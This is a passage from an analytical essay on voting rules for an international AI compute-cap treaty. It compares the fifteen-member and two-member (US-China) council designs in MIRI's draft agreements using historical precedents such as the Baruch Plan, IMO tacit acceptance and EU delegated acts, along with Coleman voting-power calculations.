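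The vote of ten to none shows why the veto mattered to Moscow. In the terms of the participation condition, the Soviet Union's chance of being outvoted was close to 100 per cent, and losing could have meant sanctions or war. Acheson later wrote that Baruch's clause added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to destroy any chance of Soviet acceptance. If a great power started building bombs, other states would have to decide whether to go to war over it, whatever the voting rule.

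The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without its clause barring vetoes on punishment for violations. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko also objected to international ownership of Soviet plants and to unlimited inspection, which he called incompatible with national sovereignty. Another obstacle was that the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm against it.

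The Soviet position on the veto softened slightly in December 1946, when the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the veto would not apply to the daily work of inspectors. He kept it for punishment, and the deadlock over the rest continued. The evidence suggests that Baruch's clause removed what little chance of agreement there was. It also suggests that a great power may accept majority decisions on routine matters more easily than on penalties. A cut to a compute cap falls between the two, since it follows from technical findings but would stop particular companies from training particular models.

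In 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose board decides by majority, with no vetoes. However, the five countries that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states accept the agency's inspections only voluntarily, and the board has never been able to order them to give up anything comparable to an AI training run.

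### Fifteen seats without a veto

MIRI has produced two drafts that take opposite sides on the veto. The earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods.

Under the book's treaty, an agency with a fifteen-member Executive Council would oversee the compute cap of 10^24 FLOP. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have reserved seats, and the other parties would elect ten states for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote. On matters of substance, the council would seek consensus for 24 hours and, if it found none, decide by a majority of those present and voting.

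A one-day limit on negotiation is far shorter than the notice periods in existing treaties or the year between their conferences. Even at a g of 20, a cap loosens by less than 1 per cent in a day, so almost all the delay would come from the technical work before the vote. The drawback is that the leading AI states have no protection, because the ten elected members could outvote all five permanent ones. Ten members are also enough for a quorum, and if only ten attend, six can change the cap.

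Two other clauses make the rule riskier for a great power. The first lets the council, again by simple majority, find that a state has broken the treaty, require it to give up AI hardware, and recommend that other states act against it, possibly with military strikes. By agreeing to this, the United States would accept for itself what the Soviet Union refused in 1946. The second requires a state that wants to leave, even after losing a vote, to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its large clusters of AI chips. These exit terms would keep the loss from being outvoted, L, high.

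The voting rules also make it harder to grant a specific exemption than to raise the cap for everyone, which the drafters may not have intended. An exemption, for example to let a medical project train above the cap, needs two thirds of the council, while raising the cap needs only a simple majority. Eight members that failed to get an exemption could therefore get the same result by raising the cap.

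The notes to the AI treaty justify this structure partly on the grounds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have failed from the start without the five nuclear powers "as central partners". That overstates the parallel, because France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect. Another reason given in the notes is that the arrangement "enables the technical body to carry out rapid decision-making". The AI treaty is meant to show what controls could look like if world leaders already recognised the danger, and a government that feared extinction might care less about losing a vote.

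The drafters also warn that governments may not trust a central organisation to stay independent of its strongest members, and say a treaty could instead begin with the United States and China alone. Such a deal could meet both sides' needs while "sacrificing the smallest amount of autonomy and transparency". It would be a simpler bargain between the two states that matter most, but bringing in other states would become a separate, later goal.

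### Two seats, two vetoes

MIRI chose the bilateral option a few months later in its new version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement's Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China. A technical body proposes changes to the cap, and either government can veto them. The council's own decisions require consensus.

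| | Book treaty | Two-state draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Fifteen states, five with reserved seats | United States and China, with room for others later |
| Changing the cap | 24 hours of talks, then a simple majority | Either member can stop it |
| Punishing a violation | Simple majority | Both members must agree |
| Exempting a project from the cap | Two thirds of the council | Technical body decides, but either member can veto |
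| Changing the voting rule | Every party must accept | Both council members must agree |
| Role of other states | One vote each in a yearly conference, and a chance of an elected seat | May recommend changes, and the council may invite some to its debates |

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for the smaller council. They say it makes power over the agreement reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities", since no agreement would work without these two governments. They also say it allows faster changes, because the agreement's flexibility "is maximized by limiting the number of parties required to modify it". Finally, they argue that requiring consensus makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions".

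Two governments can reach agreement faster than many states can reach consensus, because they can meet at short notice and each has only one other to persuade. By the earlier calculation for consensus, a cut is also far more likely to pass with two members than with forty-two. But two vetoes are slower than the simple majority in the book treaty whenever the two governments disagree, because the draft sets no date by which talks must end.

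A veto lets each state stop the other from raising the cap under pressure, but it also lets each stop the other from lowering it, and an unchanged cap permits more capable AI every year. Consensus also gives no protection if both governments want a higher cap. Their companies compete with each other, so both governments might come under commercial pressure at the same time, and no third state could stop them from agreeing to raise it.

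The main proposed answer to a loosening cap is a ban on research that would make training much more efficient. A deadlock caused by a pair of vetoes would do little damage if this ban were effective, but a great deal if it were not. If the ban held g, the factor by which training efficiency grows each year, to 1.2, a cap that nobody could revise for three years would end up permitting about 1.7 times the original amount of training. If g stayed at 3, the rate that Scher and colleagues take from past progress, the cap would permit 27 times the original amount, and at 6 it would permit 216 times.

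MIRI has kept this design in 2026. Its May summary describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China, which makes expansion sound less likely than the original report did. In the version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues repeat the proposal for a two-member council and their argument for keeping it small.

### Bargaining between two rivals

When two states both have vetoes, each can ask for something in return for its consent. This can help. For example, Washington might accept stricter inspection of its data centres if Beijing accepted a lower cap, and each would have a reason to keep to a deal it had chosen freely. But either side can also block a change to the cap to win concessions in an unrelated dispute, such as the one over Taiwan.

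The UN's early membership disputes show how slowly such trades can work. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union vetoed applicants close to the West, while the Western majority on the Council withheld the votes that Soviet allies needed. The UN admitted nobody between the end of 1950 and December 1955, when the two sides agreed on a package that let in sixteen countries, including Italy, which had applied in 1947. The package was meant to include eighteen, but the government in Taipei, which then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union vetoed Japan in return. Japan had to wait another year. A country can join the UN late without much harm to anyone else, but a compute cap would loosen almost 8,000-fold in five years at a g of 6.

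A veto-holder can also weaken the treaty without changing the cap. Under the two-state draft, both governments must agree on the budget and on the head of the technical body, who serves for four years. If one of them blocked every candidate, nobody at the body would have the authority to propose a revision or to use the emergency power to change a threshold for thirty days. The World Trade Organization has had this problem with its appeal judges, whom members appoint by consensus. The United States blocked every appointment from 2017, and since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few judges to hear a case. Drafters could reduce the risk by keeping the old head in office, and the old budget in force, until the two governments agreed on new ones.

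A veto weakens enforcement less than the Baruch Plan's history suggests. An accused government could veto a finding that it had broken the agreement, a protection Baruch wanted to abolish, but the two-state draft does not rely on such a finding. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act on its own, starting with trade restrictions and, as a last resort, using sabotage or military strikes. The council reviews the action afterwards. This is close to Acheson's view that states would respond to a serious violation whatever the voting rule. It also carries the danger he saw in such responses, because each rival would judge for itself whether the other had cheated.

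A veto could also keep the cap in place after it had stopped being useful. Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting the restrictions open, but expect governments to lift them once researchers can show that very capable AI is safe. If one power were ahead in the research needed to take advantage of this, its rival would have a reason to reject even good evidence of safety. Some supporters of slowing AI down want to keep developing models under close control during a pause, partly so the models can help with safety research. For them the veto is a serious defect, because either government could refuse the extra compute.

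### States without a vote

Under the two-state draft, a third country accepts a cap it cannot change. Scher and colleagues let other parties send proposals to the council, which must consider them but need not adopt them. Only council members pay for the organisation's regular budget, so states without a vote do not fund it. Those states would object, as supporters of equal votes do, that everyone bears the risk while two governments decide how large it may be.

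The authors expect nearly all countries to join anyway, because the United States and China have so much influence. A later MIRI post by a member of the team lists ways to persuade them. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with the costs of monitoring. Those that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions, visa bans and import bans on their AI services.

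This would probably bring in most countries, but a few have leverage. The same post lists the Netherlands and Taiwan as key players alongside the two powers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of those chips. South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory. If these governments thought the cap was too loose or too strict, they could slow the flow of chips even without a vote. That gives Washington and Beijing a practical reason to consult them. Scher and colleagues say that states with such leverage may join the council later. Each new member would add a veto, though, which would weaken their argument for a small council.

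Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project would give the United States most of the votes. Forethought considers this plan less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council than a UN-led project, but also less likely to include China. Leaving China out would be a bigger problem for a compute treaty, because a joint project could still go ahead without China, but a cap that left China free to train would not work.

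### Would two vetoes be enough to get both to sign?

Even with a veto, a leading AI state could lose by joining. An American president would have to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres and limits on the country's strongest companies. The American and Chinese governments could leave the agreement only by giving up their large chip clusters. A superpower might well hesitate to join a body that it could not safely leave, just as the Soviet Union refused one that it could not control.

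Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough today, but argue that leaders who understood the danger would see the choice differently, and that even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction should persuade them. On that view, a government that signs has already decided that an unrestrained race is worse than anything the treaty could do to it. This argument is coherent, but it makes the veto less important, because leaders that frightened might accept a majority vote, while those who are not frightened might refuse the treaty even with a veto. The two vetoes matter most for governments in between, which see a real danger but still distrust each other.

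For such governments, the two-state draft partly makes up for a deadlocked cap by requiring written approval for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must approve the run, and either may refuse or demand changes. If the United States vetoed a lower cap, training could continue under the existing one, but China could still block individual American runs as small as one hundredth of the official limit.

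The United States could respond by refusing Chinese runs, which might leave both countries doing almost no training in that range. Someone worried about the danger might welcome that, but the threat of retaliation could just as easily lead both inspectors to approve everything. The protection also runs out, because runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. If g is 6, a run of that size would match what 10^24 FLOP could do when the treaty began after a little over two and a half years. Lowering the approval threshold would again need the consent of both governments.

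## Provisional changes and decisions that pass by default

Under most voting rules, the old cap stays in force when members fail to agree, and it becomes less effective the longer they take. Drafters can alter this default without changing the required majority. They can make an official's order binding before members vote, count silence as consent, or write future cuts into the treaty so that a government has to win a vote to stop them.

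### The thirty-day order

Both MIRI drafts let the head of the technical body change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. After thirty days, the change needs the Executive Council's approval to stay in force. The treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It* gives this official, the Director-General, the same power over the list of restricted research and over the size at which inspectors must monitor a chip cluster (more than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent).

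DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, four times their cap. At a g of 6, a developer could match it with 10^24 FLOP a little over nine months after the cap took effect. If the technical body finds that this has happened and the Director-General divides the cap by four, the new cap of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP becomes binding the same day.

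Under the book treaty, the fifteen-seat council decides whether the cut stays in force from day 31. If all members vote, eight votes are enough to keep it, even if the United States and China both oppose it. A tie ends the cut, because the council rejects any change that lacks a majority.

In the two-state draft, both governments must approve an emergency change. If Beijing refuses or doesn't answer, the cap returns to 10^24 FLOP. By then, that cap permits training equivalent to about 4.6 times what it permitted at the start. An emergency change is therefore easier to stop than an ordinary one, which a government has to veto openly.

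An order that lapses achieves little, because a developer can save a partly trained model, wait a month and carry on. A run at the cap takes only days on a large cluster, so the company loses little more than a month. The order does help during that month, because the two governments negotiate with the stricter cap already in force, and the one that wants a looser cap gains nothing from delay until day 31.

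A provisional increase is much more dangerous than a provisional cut, and the book treaty's clause allows either when the change is time-sensitive. A Director-General might decide that governments urgently needed a stronger model to defend computer networks and raise the cap to 10^25 FLOP. Twenty thousand of Nvidia's older A100 chips could finish a run of that size in less than three weeks. If the council then refused the increase, the model would still exist. Drafters could avoid this by allowing only cuts to take effect provisionally.

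The thirty-day limit and the approval clause in the book treaty leave unclear whether the Director-General can issue the same order again on day 31. Read literally, they make a second order a new change with its own thirty days. A government that opposed the order would argue that reissuing it keeps the change in effect without the required approval. The Director-General could try to avoid this argument by ordering a slightly different number.

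The council's main defence would be to dismiss the Director-General, which in the book treaty takes two thirds of the votes, or ten if all fifteen members vote. Six supporters could therefore keep a Director-General in office until the end of the four-year term, even if the other nine members refused to confirm a cut and the Director-General reimposed it every month. In the two-state draft the council acts by consensus. If that also applies to dismissal, one friendly government could block it, and the other government's refusal to confirm a cut would have little effect.

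Brazil's 1988 constitution let the president issue decrees with the force of law that lapsed after thirty days unless Congress approved them. Presidents kept reissuing them, in some cases dozens of times, and the Supreme Court accepted this as long as Congress had not voted the decree down. In 2001 Congress amended the constitution to give the decrees sixty days, with one extension, and to ban presidents from reissuing a rejected or lapsed decree in the same legislative session.

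American and Chinese lawyers would surely notice the same loophole in a compute treaty, and a government that had insisted on a veto would want it closed. Drafters might still get agreement to the Brazilian court's distinction. The Director-General could then renew an order the council had not voted on, but not one a member had formally refused, so a government could still stop a cut but would have to do so openly.

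### Silence as consent at the International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, began treating silence as consent to treaty amendments because too few parties were formally accepting them. Amendments to its early treaties usually took effect only after two thirds of the parties had accepted them. Members amended the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none of those amendments received enough acceptances to enter into force. Members put them into a new convention in 1974.

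The new convention included a procedure called tacit acceptance. Once members adopt a technical amendment, it takes effect on a set date unless enough of them object first. In a treaty with 120 parties, the old procedure needed 80 governments to accept an amendment, so 41 could block it by doing nothing. Under tacit acceptance, if blocking an amendment takes objections from a third of the parties, 40 governments have to object.

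Under the 1974 safety convention, governments normally have two years to object, and never less than one. More than a third of them can stop an amendment, and so can any group whose ships make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL, has similar rules. The IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before members consider it, and two thirds of the parties present and voting must approve it. Governments then have at least ten months to object. A third of the parties, or parties with half the tonnage, can stop the amendment. Otherwise, it becomes binding six months after that period ends.

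The two periods after adoption add up to at least sixteen months. A MARPOL rule on reporting fuel consumption took that long. Members adopted it in October 2016, the objection period ended on 1 September 2017, and an IMO resolution set it to take effect on 1 March 2018. The IMO says its amendments usually take 18 to 24 months. At a g of 6, a compute cap would loosen between 15-fold and 36-fold in that time. Letting a cut pass unless members object is useful only if the periods are much shorter, such as thirty days to object and thirty more before the cut takes effect.

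The tonnage test would also need changing. If states with half of the world's AI compute could block a cut, the United States, with about 72 per cent, could do so alone. China, with about 10 per cent, would need the support of either a third of the members or the United States. If drafters set the share at 10 per cent, China's power to object would again depend on how inspectors counted its chips.

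MARPOL also lets a single government declare that it does not accept an amendment, much as the whaling convention does. Such objections do less harm in shipping than they did in whaling. The other parties treat the objector as a non-member for that amendment, and the treaty requires them to give non-members' ships no more favourable treatment than their own. A tanker registered in the objecting state must therefore still meet the rule when it docks in a foreign port. A training run, however, can take place entirely within the objecting state, so an opt-out from a compute cut would exempt it completely.

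MARPOL amendments about the structure of ships normally apply only to ships ordered after the amendment takes effect. This would be a bad rule for a compute treaty to copy, because exempting training runs already under way would give developers a reason to start large runs before every cut.

### The Net-Zero Framework

The IMO's climate rules for shipping have tested whether tacit acceptance works when a major power opposes a measure. The Net-Zero Framework would limit greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. The committee was due to adopt it that October, which would have started the ten-month period for objections.

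The Trump administration called the plan a "global carbon tax" and threatened to respond with port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs (Wittels, 2025, *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*). Two days before the expected vote, the United States also asked the committee to require explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties, which MARPOL allows the committee to do when it adopts an amendment. Most countries that spoke wanted to keep the tacit procedure. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work" (Lloyd's List, *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*). China had voted for the framework the day before but now appeared to favour the slower, explicit procedure.

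Saudi Arabia then reportedly moved to postpone the whole matter for a year (*Discussions on adoption of Net-Zero Framework adjourned to 2026*, 2025). The motion passed by 57 votes to 49. If the same 106 states had voted on adoption, supporters would have needed 71 votes to pass it and opponents 36 to block it. It isn't clear that 36 states would have voted no, since some that accepted a delay might not have opposed the framework itself.

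In 2026 the United States repeated its demand, arguing in a submission to the committee that tacit acceptance was "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue" (Shipping Telegraph, *US wants IMO to scrap net zero framework after formal submission*). It also backed a proposal from Russia, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and five other states (ENGINE, *US wants IMO to scrap net zero framework*). The framework still survived a round of talks in early September largely intact (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*).

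A working group met in London in late November. Most of the states that spoke still supported the original design, but Japan and Singapore led informal talks. The group did not adopt the summary of those talks because some members objected to recognising it formally (Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026)). The IMO had reserved 4 December to resume the postponed session and hold the vote. On 30 November it gave that day to the regular committee instead, and the vote never took place.

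The committee finished with a three-page outline of a replacement, under which the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned. The Federal Maritime Commission's chairman, Laura DiBella, had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Some states with large shipping registers also opposed it. The committee will meet for a day in April 2027 and again that October, and it may resume the postponed session the following week.

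Gao (2026) reported in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. He argued that members were looking for a compromise, and that forcing a decision could make it harder to agree later on guidelines, verification and certification. The head of a compute treaty body would have the same worry, since inspections depend on the cooperation of the governments that lose the vote.

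The United States put pressure on other governments before adoption, when tacit acceptance offers the framework no protection. The framework's opponents therefore never had to collect objections from a third of the parties or from parties with half the tonnage. American-registered ships make up less than 1 per cent of world tonnage, so the United States had almost no weight in the tonnage test.

The comparison is imperfect because the framework would have created a new charge on an entire industry, while a cut to a compute cap only updates a number. Routine updates do pass quietly. For example, no government objected by the deadline to a set of changes to oil-tanker inspections that took effect in October 2014, according to University of Oregon's *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)*. But Washington judged the procedure by how much was at stake, and for an American government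 that regards AI leadership as vital, a deep cut in the cap would be at least as serious as a shipping charge.

Drafters could make postponement harder by starting the clock when the technical body publishes its proposal, so that a cut takes effect after sixty days unless members vote it down. They could also require the same majority for a motion to delay as for a motion to reject. A great power could still threaten other members, but it would need enough of them to vote to reject or delay the cut, because an inconclusive meeting would no longer stop it.

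### The European Union's delegated acts

The EU's AI Act already has a procedure for changing its 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic-risk models by default. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements. The Commission does this by delegated act, a decision that amends details of a law under powers lawmakers have given it.

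The Commission first consults experts from each member state. It then adopts the delegated act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by three months. If neither objects, the act enters into force. Parliament can object only by a majority of all its 720 members, so 361 must vote against the act, and a member who stays away in effect supports it. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so no single government can stop the act.

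At a g of 6, the cap would loosen by 57 per cent in the first three months, and by a factor of about 2.4 if either body asked for the extension. This timetable is much faster than the Montreal Protocol's or the IMO's.

The Commission has had this power since August 2024 but does not appear to have used it by December 2026. Over those 28 months, better algorithms would have cut the compute needed for a given capability about thirteenfold if efficiency tripled each year (g = 3), and about 65-fold if it grew sixfold each year (g = 6). Letting proposals pass by default does not prevent this kind of delay, because someone must first make a proposal.

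The Commission has less need to act than a treaty body would. It can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so an outdated threshold doesn't exempt every dangerous model. A treaty cap has no such second route. Crossing the EU threshold also has milder consequences than exceeding a treaty cap, which bans the training run outright. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, and the Commission's AI Office began enforcing those duties on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

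The EU's treaties allow lawmakers to delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The American complaint about tacit acceptance rested on a similar idea, that such a large change should not take effect just because countries did not object. A threshold that triggers extra paperwork and testing may count as non-essential, but that is harder to argue for a limit that determines whether American and Chinese companies may train their next models.

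Parliament and the Council can also take the power back at any time. A similar right might reassure the United States and China about delegating cuts to a technical body. But if either country could revoke the delegation alone, it would have a veto over all future cuts. If revocation required both, neither could use it to stop a cut that only its rival supported.

### Cuts that happen unless members stop them

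The treaty itself could set the cuts in advance. Suppose the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls by a fixed factor each year, and the United States and China each have a veto over any change to the schedule. The cap then falls unless both agree to stop it, whereas without a schedule it would stay where it is unless both agreed to lower it. The veto is the same in both cases, but the schedule lets a government that wants a strict cap get one by blocking changes.

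The 1987 Montreal Protocol scheduled a cut in CFCs that would take effect by default unless parties accounting for two thirds of consumption decided against it. States with a little over a third of consumption could therefore protect the cut, but they never had to, because the parties soon agreed to deeper cuts.

The UN Security Council used a reversed veto in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. France, Germany and Britain complained in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in September, five short of the nine it needed, and the sanctions returned. Russia and China rejected the result as invalid, and a year later they vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored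 the sanctions.

Russia and China had agreed to the clause in 2015, when Iran was the state that stood to lose from it, but scheduled compute cuts would fall on the veto-holders themselves. The Iranian case also shows that a great power can undermine a decision it could not block.

The schedule would have to be based on a guess about g. The table shows how much training the cap would permit after two years, compared with the start.

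| Yearly cut in the cap | True g is 3 | True g is 6 | True g is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 times | 36 times | 400 times |
| Divide by 3 | Same as at the start | 4 times | 44 times |
| Divide by 6 | One quarter | Same as at the start | 11 times |

When algorithms improve quickly, a schedule that is wrong by a factor of two a year is still far better than no schedule. But if the cap falls sixfold a year and g is only 3, after two years developers have a quarter of the effective compute the members intended, and one government can block a correction.

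Caps also become harder to verify as they fall. A cluster of sixteen H100s, the largest that the book treaty leaves unmonitored, would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. After two years of sixfold annual cuts, the cap would be about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and the same cluster could exceed it in three weeks. The treaty would have to lower the monitoring limit on the same schedule, which would bring many more owners of small clusters under inspection.

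A schedule has a legal advantage for the United States because the Senate would approve every cut in advance when it approved the treaty. That would largely remove the judges' worry in the methyl bromide case about international bodies making American law.

Political objections would probably outweigh this. In the earlier participation example, membership with ordinary vetoes was worth 6. A schedule would raise that to 10 by preventing deadlock from loosening the cap. But a government might later want relief and lose 40 because its rival refused. If it put the chance of that above 10 per cent, it would prefer the ordinary veto. Estimates of g are so uncertain that either government could easily put the chance higher.

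Each would also suspect the other's motives for refusing relief. A falling cap hurts a country less if its developers have better algorithms, because they need fewer operations for the same result. If American companies were ahead in efficiency, Washington could keep the cuts going to hold China back while describing its position as caution. Washington would have the same fear about Beijing if a Chinese laboratory made a breakthrough and kept it secret.

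Negotiators could also weaken a compute treaty's scheduled cuts at any point before the treaty was in force. The Net-Zero Framework contained yearly targets for ships' fuel from 2028 to 2035, and the December 2026 outline reopened them before any had taken effect, without giving new numbers, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

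The two governments might more readily accept a schedule at the low end of the estimates, such as dividing the cap by three each year, because even a sceptical government could expect algorithms to improve that much. If g turned out to be 6, the cap would still become twice as loose every year, and tightening it further would take an ordinary decision that either government could veto.

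## One proposed cut decided under each rule

Suppose fifteen states have signed a treaty with a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP, and its technical body proposes halving the cap to 5 × 10^23. The members are the United States, China, two other leading AI states and eleven states without frontier developers, and all of them vote. The cut is modest, because if algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year (g = 6), it offsets less than five months of progress.

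The double majority here requires ten votes, including three of the four leading states and six of the eleven others. Under the compute weights, the United States has 70 per cent of the votes and China 12 per cent, roughly their real shares of AI compute. The other thirteen states split the remaining 18 per cent equally, about 1.4 per cent each. A decision needs 85 per cent of the votes. In each column of the table, every state that does not object votes yes.

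| Rule | Only the United States objects | Only China objects | Both object | Six of the eleven others object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Simple majority (8 votes) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Two thirds (10 votes) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Double majority | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Two thirds, with American and Chinese vetoes | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
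| Two-state council | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Compute weights, 85% | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |

"Passes" means only that the new cap becomes law, since an outvoted government might still opt out or leave.

The double majority is the only one of these rules that lets the United States and China stop the cut together but lets neither stop it alone. Either could also stop it with one of the other two leading states. The requirement for six of the eleven remaining states never changes the result, because even a proposal backed by all four leading states needs six more votes to reach ten.

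Under the compute weights, the cut would pass with 88 per cent of the votes if only China objected, so China would need three of the thirteen smaller members to vote with it to block the cut. The eleven others could block it without either power only if they all voted no, because their combined 15.2 per cent is just enough.

### Counting the combinations that pass

The American sociologist James Coleman proposed a way to compare voting rules without knowing how anyone will vote. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), which he published as a book chapter in 1971, he examined every possible combination of votes and counted each one once. The power to act is the share of combinations that pass. If a body has n members, each voting yes or no, there are 2^n combinations. If w of them pass, the power to act is

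A = w / 2^n

Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, apply this to the six-member Council of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a qualified majority required twelve. The three large states could pass a decision whatever the other three did, which gives eight winning combinations. Two large states needed both Belgium and the Netherlands. There are three pairs of large states, and Luxembourg could vote either way, which gives six more. So 14 of the 64 possible combinations passed, and the power to act was about 22 per cent. Luxembourg's vote never made a difference, because every other member had an even number of votes and the majority required was also even.

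Fifteen states can vote in 2^15, or 32,768, ways. Under unanimity, only one of these combinations passes the cut. Under a simple majority, exactly half do, because reversing every vote turns each combination that passes into one that fails, and vice versa.

Under the two-thirds rule, the cut passes with ten to fifteen yes votes. There are 3,003 ways to choose ten states that vote yes, 1,365 ways to choose eleven, 455 for twelve, 105 for thirteen, 15 for fourteen and 1 for all fifteen, which add up to 4,944.

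The double majority can be met in two cases. If all four leading states vote yes, at least six of the eleven others must join them, which can happen in 1,024 ways. If only three of the four vote yes, at least seven others must join them, which can happen in 562 ways for each of the four possible groups of three. The total is 1,024 + 4 × 562 = 3,272 ways.

With two vetoes, the cut passes only if the United States, China and at least eight of the other thirteen members vote yes, which can happen in 2,380 ways. In the two-state council, it passes only if both states vote yes, which is one of four possible combinations.

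Under the compute weights, nothing passes without the United States. If China also votes yes, the cut has 82 per cent of the weight and needs at least three of the thirteen smaller members, which happens in 8,100 of their 8,192 combinations. If China votes no, the cut needs at least eleven of the thirteen, which happens in 92 combinations. The cut therefore passes in 8,192 of the 32,768 possible combinations of all fifteen members' votes, exactly a quarter.

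The table also gives Coleman's measure of a member's power to prevent action. This is the share of passing combinations that would fail if that member changed its vote from yes to no.

| Rule | Combinations that pass | Power to act | Power to prevent: United States | China | Each of the eleven others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 | 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simple majority | 16,384 | 0.50 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
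| Two thirds | 4,944 | 0.151 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Double majority | 3,272 | 0.100 | 66% | 66% | 33% |
| Two thirds, two vetoes | 2,380 | 0.073 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Two-state council | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Compute weights, China at 12% | 8,192 | 0.25 | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| Compute weights, China at 16% | 8,192 | 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

### What the same score can hide

In the last row, China's share of the votes rises from 12 to 16 per cent and the thirteen smaller members share 14 per cent. Without China, the cut can now reach only 84 per cent, so China has a veto. The United States and China together have 86 per cent, so the other thirteen have no influence, just as Luxembourg had none. The rule is now in effect the two-state council. Yet the power to act is still 0.25, because the 92 combinations that used to pass without China now fail, while 92 that used to fail for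 lack of support from the smaller members now pass. A negotiator who compared only the power to act would therefore miss China's new veto.

China's power to prevent action is 98 per cent even with 12 per cent of the votes. That looks almost like a veto, but the cut passes if China alone objects. Like the Banzhaf index, this measure also ignores which of the smaller members are likely to side with Washington.

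A veto also does not help its holder get a proposal adopted. In *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting* (2002), Leech writes that John Maynard Keynes made this point during the talks that created the IMF. The American plan required a four-fifths majority for major decisions so that the United States could block them. Keynes objected that the rule would reduce America's power to pass changes it wanted as much as it would increase its power to block others.

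Coleman also measured this, as the power to initiate action, which is the share of failing combinations that would pass if a member changed its vote to yes. For the United States in the invented case, it is 21 per cent under a simple majority and 8 per cent under two thirds with two vetoes. Having little of this power mattered less at the IMF, where the status quo usually suited Washington. It matters more to a government that wants a compute cap kept strict, since the cap loosens whenever nothing passes.

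Changing the default has a larger effect than most changes to the required majority. If the cut took effect unless two thirds of the members voted to reject it, it would take effect in all but 4,944 combinations, so the chance of a cut would be 0.849 instead of 0.151. If a scheduled cut went ahead unless the United States and China both agreed to stop it, the chance would be 0.75 instead of 0.25.

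### When states do not vote like coins

Counting every combination equally is the same as assuming that each state decides by tossing a coin. Leech explains that this assumption stands for each member's right to vote either way, and Coleman did not present it as a prediction of behaviour. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested it as a description of real voters in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), using American and European elections, and rejected it. Elections have far more voters than a treaty council, but governments with shared allies and rivals are even less likely to vote independently.

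The next table replaces the coin tosses with three other assumptions about how members vote. In one column, the United States and China always vote against each other and the other members vote at random. In another, the United States leads a bloc of eight that includes the other two leading states and five of the eleven others, while the remaining seven members vote at random. The last column assumes that each state is 90 per cent likely to vote yes, independently of the rest.

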